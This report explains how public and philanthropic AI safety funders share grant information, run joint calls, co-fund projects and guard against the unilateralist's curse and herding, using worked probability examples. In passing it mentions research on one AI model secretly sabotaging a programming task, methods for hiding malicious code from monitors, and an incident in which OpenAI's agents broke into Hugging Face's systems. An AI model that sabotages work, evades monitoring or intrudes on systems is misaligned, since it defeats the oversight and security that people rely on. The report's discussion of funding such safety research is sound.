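# How public and philanthropic funders of AI safety research coordinate: shared information, joint calls and co-funding

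## Who funds AI safety research, and what coordination between them means

AI safety research is meant to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It covers alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend), evaluation (testing what a system can do and how it behaves) and oversight (ensuring people can monitor and correct it). Governments, foundations, individual donors and AI companies all pay for this work, and the same laboratory or nonprofit may apply to several of them in one year. Coordination means anything funders do to take account of one another's plans and grants, from an email about a shared applicant to a common fund with one set of rules.

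Private giving to the field is still small. In *Grantmaking for AI safety*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours guesses that philanthropists had given less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026. Most of the recent money came from one organisation, though that may change as employees and founders of AI companies become rich enough to give on the same scale.

### The kinds of funder

Public funders are government departments, institutes, agencies and research councils that make grants from public money. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs large grant programmes for safety research and has brought companies and foundations into one of them, the Alignment Project. The National Science Foundation is roughly the US equivalent of a research council. It runs AI Forge with DARPA, the defence department's research agency, and in autumn 2026 the programme offered US universities awards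 of about $1.5 million for a year's work, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

Philanthropic funders give private money for a charitable purpose. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), works much like a big foundation. It spends mainly the fortune of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and its staff find most grants through their own research. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors. Its staff design giving plans and recommend grants, and the donor decides whether to fund them. The Astralis Foundation runs a fund that pools money from more than a dozen people, and it accepts nothing from governments, major AI companies or those companies' employees. Manifund, which also keeps the bulletin, is a regranting platform where donors give budgets to individuals, called regrantors, who make grants in public on their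 own judgement, sometimes within days.

AI companies do most of their safety work in-house but also fund some outside research. Mercor, which supplies human experts to AI developers, set aside $5 million for outside safety researchers in September 2026. The chipmaker NVIDIA promised computing time worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Unusually for a company-linked foundation, the OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI and appoints the company's board (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*).

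Two organisations exist largely to help funders coordinate their grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has organised grant rounds since 2019, chiefly for the investor Jaan Tallinn. It uses the S-process, in which evaluators judge applications and recommend grants. Evaluators and funders state how much they value giving each project more money, and software divides the cost among the funders. Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka launched in July 2026, offers a reworked version of the S-process to anyone giving away $100,000 or more a year.

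### How much they give, and how concentrated it is

Manifund estimates each funder's giving to AI safety as follows, in millions of dollars.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic (Swiss nonprofit) | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
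| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | about 7 | about 33 |
| Sum | about 566 | about 1,850 |

These numbers are rough. They count some dollars twice, for instance when Coefficient funds a smaller grantmaker that then makes its own grants. They exclude government money and what companies spend on their own safety teams. The 2026 figures are less certain than the 2025 ones. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated Longview's 2026 figure at about $350 million by doubling half a year's growth in its running total. The November edition used $200 million, a target that Longview once published and has since taken down.

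Coefficient provided $409 million of the $566 million total for 2025, or 72%. That includes $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks in general. Counting only its dedicated AI fund, Coefficient's share is about 67%, so it is around seven dollars in ten either way. Its share is expected to fall to about 54% in 2026, because other funders are growing faster from a low base. However, funding is more concentrated among donors than the table suggests, because one donor can give through several organisations. Moskovitz also joined the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026, paying $29 million of it against Tallinn's $34 million, and he is one of the funders of Lightcone Commons.

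Coefficient Giving is so large that every other funder's best choice depends on what it does next. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argues that work on the risks is "profoundly underfunded" and that additional donors would make for a more effective coalition. Grantmakers are also scarce. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a member of Coefficient's staff describes closing an open call because the people running it were needed to seek out projects that nobody had proposed. Manifund estimates that Coefficient has about 75 people for its $1 billion, or about $13 million each, while the OpenAI Foundation has three publicly named people for an expected $250 million. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund expects to give $40 million with about one full-time employee. This shortage of staff gives funders a reason to rely on one another's judgement.

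### What the stock market listings change

As of July 2026, all the large funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for years, and few new donors had been persuaded to join them. Stock market listings by AI companies could change that. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began trading on 19 November 2026 after selling shares at $83 each. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports an estimate that the company's charitable commitments were worth about $156 billion at a share price of $95. The commitments are all in stock, so their value changes by roughly $16 billion for every $10 change in the share price. At the close on 23 November, they were worth $144 billion.

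Very little of this money can be spent yet. The largest piece is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which holds 5% of the company and has announced no timetable for giving anything away. Employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares, which the company matches at up to three to one, but a lockup bars most holders from selling for up to 180 days. Shares that employees place in donor-advised funds (charitable accounts from which the donor later recommends grants) may take longer still, because the law doesn't require these funds to pay out a minimum amount each year. The seven co-founders have separately promised 80% of their own equity, about $112 billion at the offer price. Their lockup lasts up to a year, and Anthropic's filing describes their promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

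It is also unclear how much will go to safety research. Anthropic told Olson that its safety and interpretability work will continue inside the company and that the new fund is for other kinds of giving, possibly including work on how AI affects jobs. Outside safety researchers can probably expect more money from the employees than from the fund. Still, even one per cent of the $144 billion would be $1.4 billion, about two and a half times the total in the 2025 column.

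OpenAI's listing is further off. In September, Revell (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* that the company's chief executive had ruled out that year on safety grounds. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) gives the new date as the first half of 2027. The OpenAI Foundation is already making grants. It held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025 and gave about $41 million to all causes that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) that the foundation approved $1 billion of commitments in the eight months to early December 2026 and has paid out several hundred million dollars, again across all causes. As of 1 November, the foundation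 had not published a list of its grants under "AI resilience", the programme that includes model safety, or opened a way to apply for them.

By early December 2026, the listings had changed funders' plans more than their budgets. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projects about $40 billion a year in new American giving from AI wealth. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this figure assumes both companies list. Berger expects Coefficient to grow but not to dominate. Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, warns in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

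Stan raises a different worry, that outside scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' share prices. In the example given, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient funds, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Some funders have taken steps to limit this dependence. Astralis refuses money tied to AI companies. Coefficient said in October that when it invests in AI companies it will, by default, give the equity to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its AI policy grants stay independent of any stake in those companies.

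### The life of a grant

Suppose a university laboratory wants $900,000 over two years to test whether one AI model can detect another secretly sabotaging a programming task.

A funder first sets its priorities and budget, for example $10 million for research on oversight of AI agents. It then issues a call for proposals, which sets the subject, the size of grants and the deadline. Some funders skip the call, and their staff instead write up a project they want to exist and look for someone to run it. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* calls this active grantmaking.

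Next, the laboratory applies. An application to Lightcone Commons has only four required parts: the work, the use of the money, the people involved and the logistics (Habryka, 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). Other funders ask for an abstract first and a full proposal later. Staff, outside experts or evaluators review the applications, but someone else often makes the decision. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds, for example, evaluators make recommendations, and Tallinn and Moskovitz control the money.

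After approving a grant, the funder carries out legal checks to confirm who the recipient is, that the purpose counts as charitable and that money can lawfully be sent to the recipient's country. Habryka has found it close to impossible to send grants to Russia and India. The funder then pays in a lump sum or in instalments, and the laboratory reports on what it spent and found.

The whole grant process can take days or most of a year. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making grants at scale in 2026, takes an average of five days to decide on awards of up to $20,000. Coefficient promises decisions on its open calls within three months. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, closed a call on trustworthy AI on 17 May 2026 and had announced no awards from it by 1 November.

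### Five degrees of coordination

Suppose a foundation and a government institute are both interested in the sabotage project. They could coordinate in five ways, which differ mainly in how much control each gives up over its own funding decision.

*Sharing information* leaves each funder in full control of its own decisions. The foundation tells the institute that the laboratory has applied, and perhaps what the foundation's reviewers thought. Both may still fund the same work, or both may decline. Funders can also learn some of this without talking to each other, from public records such as Manifund's Trace database, which lists more than 4,900 grants from over 800 funders.

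*Dividing the field* means the funders split up the topics before the laboratory applies. The institute takes oversight and the foundation takes interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The laboratory then deals only with the institute, which is simpler, but it has no other funder to ask if the institute says no. Coefficient divided work in this way in September 2026, when it handed its programme for people changing careers to BlueDot, with a grant to run it, and began sending applicants there.

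*Co-funding* means that two or more funders pay for the same project or programme, by any arrangement. For example, the institute might pay $500,000 for researchers and the foundation $400,000 for computing, each under its own contract. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the 2025 backers of FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit. An applicant can gain several backers by applying to each separately, so a list of backers is not in itself evidence that they talked to each other.

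A *joint call* requires the funders to talk to each other. The foundation and the institute issue one invitation with a common scope, and the laboratory writes one application, which is ranked against the others in a common selection process. The funders can keep their money in separate accounts. Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and three partners ran a joint call in 2026 on the safety of interacting AI agents.

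*Pooling money* is the closest form of coordination. Both funders pay into a fund before anyone knows which projects will apply, and one body spends the money under one set of rules. If that body backs the sabotage project, the foundation cannot withdraw its share just because its own staff would have chosen differently. Shared Horizons, Astralis's main fund, works this way.

Some schemes do not fit neatly into one of the five categories. In terms of control, Lightcone Commons counts as co-funding, because each funder chooses what to support and can leave before the round closes. But it also has a common application, a common deadline and an automatic way to split costs, which make it resemble a joint call or even a pooled fund.

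### What coordination is meant to prevent

Duplicated work is the most visible loss. In *We're building grantmaking.ai*, the team behind a public database of funding opportunities complains that every funder "independently reconstructs the same map of the ecosystem". An evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, writing in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, counted over 200 applications in the 2026 round after a first filter, against a nominal 30 hours of work, or about nine minutes each. If three funders each spend nine minutes on the sabotage project, none learns much about it, whereas one could have studied it properly and shared the result.

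Applicants also repeat work, because they have to describe the same project to each funder on a different form. Sharing information between funders reduces this repetition only if it includes the application itself. Lightcone Commons therefore imported live applications from Manifund, grantmaking.ai and the Long-Term Future Fund, an older fund for small grants that closed in August 2026. A joint call lets applicants apply once to all the funders who take part.

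Funders can also lose time when each waits in the hope that another will pay. Telling each other which projects interest them does not solve this and may make it worse, because a foundation that learns an institute might pay has more reason to wait.

Gaps are harder to see, because funders have no record of applications that nobody wrote. Coefficient's staff write in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that many critical gaps remain for which they have received no good applications. Two funders who compare their lists of projects may discover that neither has one on, say, detecting sabotage, but someone must still find a laboratory willing to do the work. Dividing the field between funders can also create gaps, when each assumes that the other covers a subject.

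## What funders share with one another: past grants, open applications, plans and judgements

When a foundation and a government institute both receive the proposal for the $900,000 sabotage project, each would like to know what the other has funded before, which applications it is considering, what it plans to fund next, and what it thinks of this laboratory. Funders share their past grants fairly freely, but they share their opinions mostly with people they trust. Some of this information also arrives much later than the rest, which limits how a funder can use it.

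### Past grants

Many of the larger funders publish lists of their grants, and Manifund's Trace database combines them. *Announcing Trace* explains that the team kept having to look up how much an organisation had raised and when, and what sort of work a funder paid for. At launch, Trace covered $2.8 billion of AI safety funding going back to 2003. By late August 2026, Manifund was drawing on 23 sources, including the funders' own pages, American tax returns, recipients' announcements and the grants of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Anyone can download the data. An AI model assigns most of the subject labels, so a search by topic may miss some grants. Where a funder publishes nothing, Manifund enters a guess and marks it as one. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, individual grants account for only 9% of the $47 million Trace records.

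Grants also appear in the lists late. Coefficient announced a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution in July 2026. According to Manifund, the grant was still missing from Coefficient's public database on 1 November, when the database showed a 2026 total of $240.6 million for its AI fund. The Long-Term Future Fund's recorded giving for 2026 more than doubled in two weeks, from $0.3 million to $0.69 million, when the fund added seven grants from the first quarter. Totals can also fall, as when the 2025 figure for Coefficient's general catastrophic-risk fund dropped from $97 million to $85 million in the autumn of 2026, apparently because staff had re-dated or reclassified some grants.

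So the institute can't rely on Trace to find out whether the foundation approved the sabotage project last month. The institute might learn from Trace that the foundation has funded this laboratory twice since 2023, or that few funders have paid for work on sabotage. That helps it choose the subject of its next call or decide whom to ask for an opinion.

### Open applications

Funders need to see applications while they are still open if they are to avoid funding the same work twice or to share its cost. Lightcone Commons largely makes this possible. When it imported other funders' live applications, it emailed the applicants to explain how they could edit the imported copies. A foundation that joins can also bring in the proposals it is already considering, as *Lightcone Commons* explains, and it can read all the other applications before it commits any money. A laboratory may therefore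 get money from a funder it never approached. Applicants can revise their text at any time after submitting it, so the information can be days rather than months old.

In a 2026 grant round that grantmaking.ai ran with Manifund, reviewers endorsed 91 of the 581 applications, but the $1 million available went to only 33 projects. That left at least 58 endorsed projects in the shared pipeline for other funders to consider. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) also describes public profiles where an organisation can post how long its money will last and how its applications to other funders are going. A funder could then learn about those applications from the applicant itself, without anyone breaking a confidence.

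Public funders tend to release totals. When UK AISI announced the first 60 grantees of its Alignment Project, it reported that it had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101 for full applications. A foundation would probably learn more from reading the 41 shortlisted proposals outside this first group than from any list of past grants, because the institute had already picked them out of more than 800.

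### Plans

Funders can learn of one another's plans months before any money is paid out, early enough to change which topics they choose. The most public form of plan is a research agenda. The Alignment Project's agenda, UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, sets two goals: to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and to design systems that don't attempt them. It lists questions by academic discipline and says that a longer entry doesn't mean a higher priority, since the detail mostly reflects what the institute and its collaborators have worked on so far. The foundation can therefore tell that the institute would consider the sabotage project, but not how high a priority it would be.

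Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, was more explicit. Its *TAIS RFP*, part of a 2025 call for technical research, described 21 research areas and starred seven favourites, including control evaluations, which test whether an AI system could sabotage its developers if it tried. A dagger marked three areas where proposals would face a high bar: more transparent model architectures, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence. Another funder could see that a good proposal on transparent architectures would struggle to win funding from Open Philanthropy, and could look for such proposals itself.

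The 2025 call has closed, and Manifund's bulletin for 1 November 2026 lists no open call for technical research at Coefficient. The closest current equivalent is Project Tailwind, which opened on 9 September. It invites founders to start new safety organisations, lists initiatives that Coefficient wants to fund, and offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Other funders can still see what Coefficient thinks is missing, but mostly as organisations to build rather than research questions to answer.

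Published plans can also turn out wrong. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to give $2–4 million through the Freedom track of its 2026 main round, but recommended $31 million. Another funder that had moved into the same area because it looked neglected would have been badly mistaken.

### Judgements

Brooks complains that what experienced grantmakers think "lives in private conversations that never reach new funders". Lightcone Commons tries to get more of it into writing. Its evaluators have four settings for each write-up:

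- private to the evaluator
- open to people the evaluator names
- open to all funders and evaluators
- open to everyone on the platform except applicants, which adds observers and the people who hold budgets for immediate grants

All funders and evaluators can see each evaluator's ranking of projects by default. Evaluators also have a financial reason to share their reasoning, because they earn 2% of the money that funders give on their recommendations, and funders are more likely to follow an evaluator whose reasoning they can read.

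The Survival and Flourishing Fund is more guarded about sharing opinions on disputed grants. In 2026, Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs the fund's rounds, asked nine outside organisations to give a positive or negative opinion, or abstain, on 30 to 35 proposals. According to the fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), SFC typically tells evaluators how many opinions were positive and how many negative. Only SFC's staff and the funders see who said what, so evaluators may know how many organisations opposed a grant but not why.

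Some judgements are public. Manifund thinks early comments by two of its regrantors probably helped Timaeus, a research nonprofit, raise more money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Organisations share other judgements privately, by agreement. In 2023, Longview let Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, see its private reasoning on a selection of grants. Giving What We Can (2023) then planned to put half the budget of its own risk fund into one of Longview's funds. Judgements can change a funder's decision more directly than the other three kinds of information, but they can also spread one funder's mistake to others.

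### Calls, shared advisers and changes of job

Funders learn much of what they know about each other through personal contact. The field is small enough to allow this. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, whose author was then moving from Coefficient to Astralis, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full time. It describes talking to grantmakers at other organisations about current work so that they can advise each other on relevant decisions. In *Closing the LTFF*, an outgoing manager of the Long-Term Future Fund reports regularly advising new funds entering the field.

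Funders share advisers too. The advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' programme on trustworthy AI includes JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and Ajeya Cotra, who used to work at Coefficient. Michael Belinsky, who led Schmidt's safety programme, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026.

All this shows that funders have ways to share information, but there is much less evidence of what they share. None of these accounts describes a grant that changed because of a call, or how often officials at public funders take part. Someone who sits on an advisory board may not discuss one funder's applicants with another funder.

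### Obstacles to sharing more

Applications contain private material, such as salaries, unpublished ideas and, for the sabotage project, perhaps a working method for hiding malicious code from a monitor. Lightcone Commons therefore asks each new funder to join an introductory call, partly to check that it will handle applicants' information with care. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* describes this trust as the only restriction on who can take part. Trust is harder to establish as more funders join, and according to the launch post, more evaluators will probably limit who can read their write-ups if the platform grows.

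Being candid about people is even harder. A grantmaker often has to judge whether a particular researcher can do the work, and because the field is small, putting doubts in writing can hurt that researcher's chances with other funders. Brooks recognises that public criticism could harm people and projects, and hadn't yet decided how grantmaking.ai should handle it. One option was to show negative comments only to verified funders. Critics also have reason to be careful, since they may need money from the people they criticise. Five of the nine organisations on SFC's panel have not agreed to let SFC name them.

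Public bodies also have legal duties. In Britain, the Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request information held by a government department, with exemptions for material given in confidence and for commercial secrets. A foundation that emails UK AISI a frank opinion of a laboratory therefore can't be sure that the email will stay private. Parliament excluded the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, another British public funder of AI safety work, from the Act. Public funders must also keep competition fair. If one applicant's reviewers have read a foundation's private criticism and the other applicants' reviewers have read nothing similar, the applicants aren't competing on the same terms, and the one criticised has had no chance to reply. A public funder can reduce this problem by asking every applicant the same questions about other funding and accepting outside opinions only through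 its formal review.

### Should one funder learn that another refused?

Suppose the foundation turns down the sabotage project in March, while the institute is still reading the application. Should the institute find out? It can't learn this from the public lists of grants, which don't include refusals. The word "refused" also doesn't show what kind of information the refusal contains. If the foundation has run out of money or dropped the subject, the refusal is information about its plans. If the budget doesn't add up, that is a fact about the application. The refusal is a judgement of the project only if the foundation thinks the research is poor or the people unreliable.

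Funders sometimes reject good projects for reasons that have little to do with quality. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* reports that Coefficient regularly rejected or delayed promising proposals because it lacked the staff to evaluate them. In 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund expected to fall $640,000 a month short of what it needed for projects it wanted to support (calebp, 2023, *EA Funds organisational update*). In SFF's 2026 round, SFC didn't process some grants that SFF's evaluators had recommended.

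Linch (2023) warns in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* that other grantmakers sometimes have a reason for not funding a fairly well-known project. A funder that ignores this will tend to fund projects that better-informed funders have turned down. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* similarly argues that if a funder thinks more highly of a project than its peers do, that is evidence that it has overrated the project.

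The foundation's refusal alone should hardly change the institute's mind about a project. Suppose that, of 100 applications, 90 are for good projects and 10 are for harmful ones, and that the foundation wrongly refuses 70% of the good projects and wrongly accepts 10% of the harmful ones. These rates are invented, but a high refusal rate is realistic when money and staff are short. The foundation then refuses 63 good projects and 9 harmful ones, so a refused project still has an 87.5% chance of being good, compared with 90% before the foundation reviewed it.

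The reason for the refusal can matter far more. Suppose the foundation cites a specific danger when it refuses six of the nine harmful projects and, wrongly, three of the 63 good ones. Two-thirds of the projects refused on those grounds are then harmful.

This suggests that funders should share reasons that others can check, such as a cost already covered by another grant or a past safety incident. They should keep refusals without reasons to themselves, at least until the other funder has formed its own view. Where possible, they should tell the applicant what they have shared and let the applicant respond. Even a reason that isn't about the research can be useful. In October 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund publicly withdrew a recommended grant because, it said, the recipient's public statements were contrary to its values. Other funders could see the objection and decide whether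 it mattered to them.

### What happens when funders copy one another

Sharing verdicts can make a good project less likely to be funded if funders copy one another. Suppose, with the same invented error rates, that four funders could each pay for a whole project. If they judge independently, the chance that all four refuse a good project is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24%, so it has a 76% chance of being funded. If three of them copy the first, its chance is 30%.

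Independent decisions also make harmful projects more likely to be funded. If each of four funders has a 10% chance of accepting such a project, the chance that at least one accepts it is 34% when they decide independently (1 − 0.9⁴) and 10% when they copy one another's decisions. The table adds two other rules that four independent funders could adopt.

| Rule | Good project gets money | Harmful project gets money |
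|---|---|---|
| Three funders copy the first | 30% | 10% |
| Any one of four can fund it | 76% | 34% |
| At least two of four must approve | 35% | 5% |
| Any one of four can block it | 0.8% | 0.01% |

If 90 of every 100 applications are good, letting any one funder approve a project leads to about 41 more good projects and 2.4 more harmful ones per 100 applications than copying does. That is worthwhile unless the average harmful project does more than about 17 times as much harm as the average good project does good. Most bad grants do far less harm than that, because they only waste money. A grant that leads someone to publish a reliable way of evading AI monitoring might do more. For grants like that, the two-approval rule looks attractive, and it also leads to more good projects and fewer harmful ones than copying does.

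Letting everyone copy one funder makes sense only if that funder is much better than the rest. If four independent funders each wrongly refuse 70% of good projects, all four will refuse about 24% of them, so a single funder would have to wrongly refuse no more than 24% to match them. This is possible, since one reviewer who spends a day on an application may well do better than four who spend nine minutes each.

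### The unilateralist's curse and herding

The 34% in the table is an example of the unilateralist's curse, a general problem described in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). It arises when several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each acts on a private estimate of whether it would do good. Whoever has the highest estimate decides what happens, and the more people there are, the more likely it is that somebody's estimate is much too high. Random errors are enough to cause the problem, even if nobody is selfish or biased.

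In their model, an initiative has a true value *V*\*, and each of *N* people sees that value plus a random error. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is at most *x*, then one person correctly sees a harmful initiative as not worth taking with probability *F*(−*V*\*). The chance that at least one of the *N* people goes ahead anyway is

*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*\*)^*N*.

If errors in estimating an initiative's value are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, an initiative with a true value of −1 has about a 16% chance of going ahead when one person decides, and about a 50% chance when four people judge it independently and any one of them can go ahead.

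Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same mathematics applies in reverse when any one person can stop something. The decision then depends on the lowest estimate, and too little gets done. The last row of the table is an extreme case, in which four funders with vetoes would almost never fund a good project.

Of the two organisations that run the S-process, Lightcone Commons gives funders and evaluators no way to block one another's grants, while SFC can decline to process a grant that it thinks would do more harm than good. SFC at first told evaluators that its outside panel could veto grants, but later called this a miscommunication. Its chief executive acknowledged that the 2026 process had caused confusion, delays and "backlash from some Evaluators".

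Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that in many fields society already has protection against the unilateralist's curse. A chemist who finds a promising but possibly dangerous drug molecule should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. In Armstrong's view, the curse matters most where a small chance of disaster, weak regulation and new technology leave no such protection, and he names future AI as a case that combines all three. For AI safety funders, this suggests saving extra caution for the few projects whose results nobody could contain afterwards, rather than applying it to proposals such as a badly planned training course.

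*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further and argues that society already discourages people from acting alone, partly by withholding money from them. It cites Bostrom and colleagues' concession that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom existing institutions tried to suppress. It argues that anyone who wants to stop a project should point to its specific harms, which is a reasonable demand to make of a funder that warns others against a grant. However, as several commenters reply, past successes are weaker evidence where one mistake could be irreversible.

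Herding is the opposite failure: funders defer to one another so much that they all make the same mistake. There are anecdotal signs of it among AI safety funders. Until 2023, the chairs of two grantmaking funds at EA Funds, including the Long-Term Future Fund, also worked at Open Philanthropy. Some fund managers thought they should give Open Philanthropy's opinion more weight than either calebp or Open Philanthropy's own grantmaker thought necessary. The two organisations then separated their staff, partly to bring more diverse perspectives into funding. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* also describes large, cautious regranting organisations that "make correlated mistakes".

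A commenter on the essay about the curse explains that counting opinions doesn't solve the problem, because if most people take theirs from the same guru, their agreement adds little to the guru's own view. Similarly, four refusals from funders who all consulted the same adviser are little more informative than one. The 76% in the table is therefore a best case. If the four funders copied each other on half of all applications and judged the rest independently, a good project's chance of being funded would fall to 53%.

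### Facts before verdicts

Bostrom and colleagues' first remedy for the curse is for everyone to share their data and reasoning. This can also reduce herding, provided that funders share facts before they decide and judgements afterwards. The foundation and the institute could begin by sharing the application, the budget, the laboratory's other grants and any facts they have checked. Each would then write down a provisional decision and its reasons before they compare decisions and discuss where they differ. Both would know about a correction to the budget before deciding, but the foundation's general impression of the laboratory could not influence the institute's provisional decision.

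Lightcone Commons, by contrast, shows evaluators some of other people's judgements before they form their own. Its staff read each application first and rate it from one to five stars, and evaluators see the rating when they open the application. In future rounds, they will also see earlier comments about the same organisation if the commenters made them widely visible. Some sorting is hard to avoid with so many applications, but showing the ratings lets a single team's first impression influence every evaluator. One reader of the launch post asked whether staff ratings would end up steering the money. The platform could reduce that risk by hiding the stars and other people's rankings until an evaluator has submitted a provisional ranking.

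Discussion takes time and may not end in agreement, so Bostrom and colleagues also propose a remedy that requires no discussion. Each funder sets a higher bar for a project when others could fund it too. In their example, the true values of projects average zero, and both these values and the errors in judging them have a standard deviation of 1. A lone funder should back any project it rates above zero. If there are two funders, each should require a rating of at least 0.54, and if there are four, at least 1. To set its bar, a funder needs to know roughly how many others could fund the project, which it can learn from a shared list of applications without seeing the others' judgements.

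The third remedy is to let the group decide what happens while its members go on disagreeing. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) sums this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Under the two-approval rule, for example, the foundation could still believe that a risky project is worthwhile, and say so openly, but hold back its money until a second funder had independently reached the same conclusion.

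Funders should handle dangerous information differently. If the sabotage project had produced a method that defeated current monitors, circulating the details to every possible funder could cause the harm they were trying to prevent. Bostrom and colleagues give this as a limit on their first remedy. The foundation could instead tell the institute that a specific danger exists and let one person there, whom both sides trust, examine the details.

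## Who pays when several funders want the same project

Suppose the foundation and the institute have shared information and both want the $900,000 sabotage project to go ahead. Either could pay for all of it, but each would rather the other did so that it could spend its own money on something else.

### Funging and counterfactual impact

The counterfactual impact of a grant is the difference between what happens with the grant and what would have happened without it. If the institute would have paid for the sabotage project anyway, the foundation's $900,000 frees the same amount for the institute's next choice, so the foundation in effect pays for that next choice rather than the sabotage project. Grantmakers call this displacement of one funder's money by another's "funging".

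A grant can still be worthwhile when it replaces money another funder would have given. Suppose the foundation thinks there is a 60% chance that the institute would have paid for the sabotage project, and considers the institute's next choice 70% as good. The foundation's grant is then worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 82% of its value if nobody else were interested. If the foundation sees no value in the institute's next choice, the figure is 40%. So before it decides, the foundation needs some idea of what the institute would do with the money it saved.

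Small donors to AI safety usually need to consider what Coefficient would have done without their donation. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a post by one of the evaluators in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, says that Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient's grants, is often happy for more flexible donors to skip the organisations it fully funds and support good projects that it won't fund itself. This arrangement suits everyone, provided that the smaller donor knows which projects Good Ventures will fully fund and which it won't fund.

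### The waiting game

Suppose each funder thinks the sabotage project would do as much good as $1.2 million spent on its own next-best projects. If both offer to pay, they split the cost equally. The table shows each funder's gain in thousands of dollars, with the foundation's first.

| | Institute offers to pay | Institute waits |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation offers to pay | 750, 750 | 300, 1,200 |
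| Foundation waits | 1,200, 300 | 0, 0 |

Each funder should wait if it expects the other to pay, and pay if it expects the other to wait, since a gain of $300,000 is better than nothing. But neither knows what the other will do. If both reason in the same way, the only stable outcome is for each to offer to pay with a probability of 40%, where offering and waiting are equally good (300 + 450*p* = 1,200*p*). The project then goes unfunded 36% of the time, even though either funder would rather pay for all of it than see it go unfunded. Each gains $480,000 on average, compared with $750,000 if they agreed to split the cost.

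If each funder values the project at only $600,000, splitting the cost would still leave each $150,000 better off. But without an agreement, each does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so the project gets no funding. If the other pays, a funder that waits gains $600,000 instead of $150,000, and if the other waits, a funder that pays alone loses $300,000.

Real funders can change their minds, so a project may start late rather than never. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* says that investors want to be first because early investors get the most equity for each dollar, whereas in charity "everyone wants to be last". The platform's operators also believe that philanthropists give less over time when they feel they are paying more than their share, but they offer no figures.

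The problem is older than AI safety funding. Holden Karnofsky wrote about it in *Donor Coordination and the "Giver's Dilemma"* (2014), when GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded, was advising Good Ventures on how much to give to charities that GiveWell also recommended to the public. In his example, two donors are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap, so each has a reason to wait for the other and neither has a reason to be honest about its plans. Good Ventures could afford to fill many of the gaps itself, but the public would then have had little reason to give to those charities.

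### Fixed shares

GiveWell's approach in those years was for Good Ventures to pay part of what GiveWell's top charities needed and leave the rest to other donors. A fixed share like this removes much of the other funders' reason to wait. If the foundation will pay half the cost of the sabotage project whatever happens, the institute can't get it to pay the full cost by waiting.

Funding only half of a project causes problems when no other funder provides the rest. A charity that distributes bednets can distribute half as many with half the money, but a laboratory with $450,000 of the $900,000 it needs may be unable to hire for two years, and half an experiment may be worth nothing. The foundation must then either break its own rule, which gives other funders a reason to wait next time, or let a good project fail while it still has money to give. Somebody also has to decide how to split the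 cost. Equal halves are simple but seem unfair if one funder has ten times the other's budget or cares much less about the project.

### Matching

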